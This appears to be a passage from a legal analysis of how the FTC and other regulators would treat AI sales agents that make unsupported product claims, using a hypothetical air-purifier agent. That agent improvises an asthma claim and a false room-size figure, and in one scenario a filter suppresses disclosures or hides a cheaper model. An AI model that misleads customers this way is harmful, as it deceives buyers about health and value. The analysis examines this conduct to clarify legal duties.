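The records that help a deployer correct its agent would also be the main evidence in a case against the deployer. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have taken public action over a product claim that an AI sales agent improvised. A customer seeking compensation brought the Air Canada case. The FTC has brought many cases involving AI, but most concern what companies said about their AI products or about the money buyers would make with them.

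### The FTC's AI cases

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint alleging that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had hired no lawyers. DoNotPay's website also displayed praise attributed to the Los Angeles Times, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosted (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

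DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and to "possess and rely upon" competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its services perform. One advocacy group had asked the FTC to also require clear disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice, and another had asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, saying its ban on misleading and unsupported claims was enough.

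That reply fits poorly with the second view, which would treat a well-tested agent as a reasonable basis for what it says. The FTC treated testing as a way to support a particular product claim, not as a separate duty. By that logic, a purifier company that tests its agent has evidence for the claim "our assistant is accurate", but still needs other evidence for a claim about asthma.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developers had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing, but customers submitted marketing text. Testing on non-academic text showed about 53% accuracy. A vendor that advertises its sales agent as "99% accurate" could repeat Workado's mistake if it tested the agent only on easy questions.

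The FTC approved the final Workado order in August 2025. The order requires the company to hold evidence when it first makes a claim "and each time such representation is made thereafter", according to CyberScoop. An AI sales agent might repeat one claim thousands of times, and a deployer under a similar order would need evidence each time. It would therefore have to withdraw the claim as soon as a product change made the old test irrelevant.

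Air AI sold "conversational AI", a product much like an AI sales agent, which it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC (2025) sued the company and its owners in August 2025, alleging that they had promised buyers tens of thousands of dollars in earnings within days or months and had rarely honoured their refund guarantee. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The charges concerned what Air AI told the businesses that bought its software, not what the software told their customers.

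Air AI settled in March 2026. The FTC announced a judgment of $18 million but suspended all but $50,000 because the company and its operators could not pay the full amount. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate substantiation. It has the force of law once a federal judge in Arizona signs it.

DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes a fourth settlement, with Growth Cave. The company had claimed that its software would automate nearly all the work of running an online course, but users had to upload advertisements and set appointments by hand.

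Because these companies settled, no court ruled on whether their evidence was adequate. The orders still show how the FTC would probably approach a sales agent. Ferguson wrote that AI companies must be as honest with customers as any other business, and the DoNotPay order uses almost the same words about evidence as the 1984 policy statement.

### How an investigation would run

Usually only the customer and the company see a chat, whereas rivals, journalists and passers-by can see a misleading poster and complain about it. The customer also cannot tell whether the company has evidence for its claims. A regulator would probably learn of the problem from a disappointed buyer's screenshot, a former employee or test conversations it runs itself.

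The DoNotPay order expressly allows FTC staff to pose as consumers without identifying themselves. Such test conversations work well only if the investigator knows what to ask. At Javo's estimated rate of one unsupported claim in 167 conversations, 100 randomly chosen conversations would give only a 45% chance of finding one. But if the purifier agent makes the asthma claim to one parent in five who asks, 20 conversations about asthma would give a 99% chance of finding it. The investigator should ask the question as an ordinary parent would, because a claim that took an hour of coaxing would be weak evidence of what customers hear.

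The FTC often begins with a private letter asking for a company's substantiation. If it needs more, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, for documents, written answers and testimony. For the purifier company, the agency would probably ask for every conversation in which the agent mentioned asthma, wheezing or allergies, along with the evidence the company held on those dates. Its lawyers would work out what each answer conveyed, and an expert would assess whether the evidence supported it.

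In *FTC v. QT, Inc.* (2006), a federal trial court in Illinois required the sellers of a bracelet that supposedly relieved pain to establish what evidence they had relied on. The FTC then had to prove that this evidence was inadequate. A company that deploys a sales agent therefore needs the agent's logs more than the FTC does. The FTC can use a customer's screenshot to prove that the agent made a claim, but only the company's records can show that the agent based the claim on a test report.

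Those records could also make matters worse for the company by showing that the agent found nothing in the substantiation file and guessed, that the checker flagged the asthma claim and the system sent it anyway, or that an employee read the answer in May and the agent was still giving it in August. Running the agent again would not replace a missing log, because the model composes a new answer each time and the vendor may have updated the model since.

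Failing to check claims does not protect a company from an order to stop making them, because the FTC does not have to prove that the company knew about them. Ignorance helps more against penalties and refunds, which often depend on knowledge.

A company under an order can no longer choose which records to keep. DoNotPay's order requires it to keep a copy of each unique advertisement that makes a covered claim, the material it relied on for the claim, and any evidence that contradicts the claim or calls it into question, including complaints. Almost every chat with a sales agent is unique, so the same wording would probably require a deployer to keep nearly every chat in which the agent makes a covered claim. Notes from the deployer's reviewers marking an answer as unsupported would count as contrary evidence.

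### Orders, refunds and penalties

A first violation usually results in an order to stop, which typically lasts 20 years. Breaking that order can lead to civil penalties, whereas the original deception usually cannot.

The 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* ended the agency's usual way of getting refunds, which relied on its power to seek injunctions. The agency can still sue directly for refunds if a company breaks certain FTC rules, which is one reason the charges under the telemarketing and business opportunity rules mattered in the Air AI case. To get refunds for ordinary deception, it must first win an administrative order and then bring a second case in court, where it has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

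An improvised claim is a poor fit for that test at first, because nobody at the purifier company knew what the agent would say. The FTC's case would be much stronger for customers who bought the device after an employee had read the asthma claim and left the agent running. A company can also agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did.

The FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation through a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which lists practices it has already found unlawful in contested cases. In April 2023 it sent a notice about substantiation to about 670 companies, mainly sellers of non-prescription drugs, homeopathic products, supplements and foods with health claims. The listed practices include making an objective product claim without a reasonable basis, making a health claim without competent and reliable scientific evidence, and misrepresenting the level of proof. A company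 that then engages in one of these practices with actual knowledge that it is unlawful can owe up to $53,088 per violation, the amount the FTC set in January 2025.

In another case, over earnings claims, the FTC said the sellers had carried on after receiving its notices on money-making opportunities and endorsements. A purifier company that had received the substantiation notice would struggle to claim that it did not know the law, but it could still argue that it did not know what its agent was telling parents. The statute requires knowledge that the practice is unlawful, and it is unclear whether general knowledge of the rule is enough when no person knew of the particular claim. The company's argument would be much weaker once an employee had read the transcripts.

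British law gives the regulator a more direct route. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a purifier company with a turnover of £20 million, the limit would be £2 million. The CMA does not need to have warned the company beforehand, and it can also require the company to compensate customers.

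### Whether each conversation is a violation

A limit of $53,088 per violation means little until someone counts the violations. If one bad catalogue entry leads the agent to mislead 100 customers on 40 different days, there are at least three plausible totals:

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying mistake | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each day on which the agent made the claim | 40 | About $2.1 million |
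| Each conversation containing the claim | 100 | About $5.3 million |

The best precedent favours counting each conversation as a separate violation. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), the publisher had broken an FTC order by mailing imitation cheques in its promotions, and the Third Circuit counted each of the 17,940,521 mailings as a violation. A chat, much like a letter, reaches one customer, and each customer decides separately whether to buy.

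A deployer could answer that the publisher designed its mailing and sent it on purpose, whereas the agent repeated an error that nobody had chosen. That difference seems more relevant to the size of the penalty than to the number of violations. Courts have wide discretion below the maximum, and for violations after a penalty notice the statute requires them to consider culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. Reader's Digest paid $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing.

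The choice of unit still affects how companies settle, because the theoretical maximum shapes the negotiation. It also gives a deployer a reason to search its transcripts daily, because a mistake that involves three conversations after one day may involve a thousand if it goes uncorrected for a year.

### Lawsuits by customers and competitors

Private plaintiffs in the United States usually have to prove that a claim is false. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a non-profit sued a maker of homeopathic remedies in California. The non-profit offered no evidence that the remedies did not work, and argued that the company should have to prove that they worked. The court refused to shift the burden. California law lets public prosecutors and certain agencies demand an advertiser's evidence, but does not give private plaintiffs that power.

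The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule in *Kwan v. SanMedica International* (2017), a case about a supplement that supposedly raised human growth hormone. The rule is a serious obstacle for the parent of an asthmatic child, who can easily show that the agent said the purifier should help but would need expensive expert evidence to prove that it could not. The false claim about the 40 m² room would be easier to challenge, because an engineer could test the device or do the calculation.

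A claim that "studies show" something is a partial exception, since a plaintiff can prove it false by showing that no such studies exist. Some courts go further when one company sues another. In *Novartis Consumer Health v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a dispute over the name of a night-time heartburn remedy, the Third Circuit held that a court may treat a completely unsubstantiated advertising claim as false without further proof from the competitor.

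Competitors sue over false statements in "commercial advertising or promotion" under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Courts have generally read those words to require that a statement reach a substantial part of the market. In *Fashion Boutique of Short Hills v. Fendi USA* (2002), a New Jersey shop accused staff at Fendi's New York store of telling customers that the shop sold fake or inferior goods. The shop had evidence of 27 such remarks in a market of thousands of customers. The Second Circuit held that these were too few to count as advertising or promotion.

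An AI agent's remark to one shopper looks much like a shop assistant's, so a rival purifier maker that sued over it could lose on the same ground. The rival would have a stronger case if the agent had told thousands of shoppers that "studies show" the company's purifier is the best. The Second Circuit distinguished isolated remarks from an organised campaign to reach the market, and a company that instructs one agent to handle all its customers has organised its selling far more tightly than Fendi had. But if the agent improvised the claim, the company could reply that it had never campaigned on it.

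In practice, the rival also needs enough facts to start a lawsuit before a court will order the company to hand over transcripts. Until then, the rival can see only what the agent tells test shoppers the rival has sent. The FTC can demand the transcripts first and decide afterwards whether it has a case.

### When other countries require evidence

The UK, Canada and the United States expect at least some sellers to have evidence before making a claim. The EU and Australia put more weight on the evidence a seller can produce when an authority asks for it.

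| | When the evidence is due | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FTC) | Before the claim | The seller identifies its evidence, and the FTC proves it inadequate |
| UK advertising code | Before publication | The advertiser proves the claim |
| EU | When a court or authority requires it | The trader proves the claim, if ordered to |
| Canada | Before a performance claim | The seller proves it did an adequate and proper test |
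| Australia | Usually after a notice from the regulator | The regulator proves the claim misleading, with an exception for predictions |

The British code, which the Advertising Standards Authority applies, requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. This requirement closely resembles the FTC's rule, but it may not cover sales chats. The code applies to marketing on a company's own website but excludes live oral communications such as telephone calls, and a typed conversation with an AI agent has features of both. The authority cannot fine anyone, but it publishes its rulings and can refer persistent offenders to regulators with legal powers.

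Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient. This resembles the later-evidence reading of the American duty. If the purifier agent guesses that the device uses 35 watts and a later test confirms it, the company can use that test as proof. Without clinical evidence, the company would still lose a case over the claim that the purifier helps with asthma, and nobody would have to prove that claim false. A European authority can therefore act against most of the claims that the American rule prohibits, except those that turn out to be true.

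Canada punishes true claims that a seller failed to test. Its Competition Act prohibits claims about a product's performance, efficacy or length of life that are not based on "an adequate and proper test", and requires the seller to prove that it ran one. The telephone company Rogers advertised that its Chatr service dropped fewer calls than new competitors' services. In 2013 an Ontario court found that the claim was not false or misleading, but that Rogers had not tested it properly in some cities before advertising it there. The court later imposed a penalty of C$500,000.

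Canadian law also covers one-to-one selling more clearly than the Lanham Act. It treats a sales pitch to one person in a shop, at the door or over the telephone as a representation to the public, and does the same for anything a seller transmits to a member of the public. Since June 2025, private parties have been able to ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring such a case if it would serve the public interest. A Canadian consumer group might therefore be able to pursue the purifier company over a missing test, which private plaintiffs in California cannot do.

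In Australia, the consumer regulator can send a company a substantiation notice, which gives it 21 days to produce material that could support a claim. The notice helps the regulator decide whether to investigate, and does not itself shift the burden of proof. But the law treats a prediction as misleading unless the company produces evidence that it had reasonable grounds for making it. "It will help your son sleep through the night" would probably fall under that rule, so an AI sales agent in Australia might face a stricter test for its promises than for its descriptions.

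### The FTC's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

All these rules concern what a seller says about a product. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed a theory about how companies design the AI systems that make the claims. It appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The FTC does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

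According to Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, the central premise of the FTC's proposal is that AI companies have told people, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other objective would then be deceiving its users. Reed Smith (2026) explains that the company could avoid this by repeatedly and conspicuously disclosing what the system puts ahead of users' requests and expectations. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that force companies to alter their models' outputs, and gives Colorado's AI law as its example.

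Sayyed supports parts of the proposal but thinks the FTC has ignored its own rules on implied claims. The agency relied partly on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he considers puffery, and presented no surveys of what people took them to mean. It also cited a figure that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed says this may show that users rely on the answers, but not what they expect about a system's training. The FTC alleges that companies train models to distort facts, and he found that its main support for this was one news report about an employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC should hold itself to a standard comparable to the reasonable basis it demands from advertisers.

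The civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, 2026). They argue that developers cannot build a useful model without choosing how it should behave, so the FTC has no neutral version against which to measure distortion. They compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to drop their editorial slant or print a prominent disclaimer, and say it violates the First Amendment. The National Consumer Law Center objects to the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate (*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*). Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing from a free-market position in *Public Comment re*, warn that replacing many regulators with one is no improvement if the rules still burden innovation and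 expression.

The free-speech objection is much weaker against ordinary substantiation cases. Whether a purifier removes 95% of smoke particles is a question of fact, and the civil liberties groups accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm.

The proposal does not seem aimed at sellers that filter unsupported claims out of their agents' answers, even though filtering deliberately changes what customers read. Steptoe describes the target as companies that "intentionally steer AI outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect". Removing an unsupported claim about asthma brings the answer closer to what customers expect, since a customer who asks a factual question wants a supported answer. The proposal also distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations caused by technical limits, so an invented claim would usually fall outside it,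 though the reasonable-basis rule would still apply.

The proposal is less clear about refusals. It exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. An agent that sells purifiers and declines health questions fits neither exemption. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal frustrates a user's objective in the same formal sense as the steering that the FTC condemns. But the proposal, as quoted by IAPP, accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with "succinctness, clarity, relevance" and other aims. An agent that says "I can't advise on health" also discloses the limit, so the customer can look elsewhere.

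The same reasoning would apply to a filter that protects sales. If the purifier company's filter deleted "we have not tested it for asthma" because it put buyers off, or removed every mention of the $120 model, the company would be steering answers towards an undisclosed objective. The FTC's examples are ideological, but Sayyed argues that the principle should apply to any objective, provided that the FTC has evidence of a specific consumer expectation and the difference between that expectation and what customers get matters to them. Most shoppers surely expect a shop's assistant to favour the shop's own products, but they may not expect one that offers to "find the right purifier for your room" to hide a cheaper model that would be adequate. Even without adopting the proposal, the FTC could challenge that conduct as a misleading implied claim.
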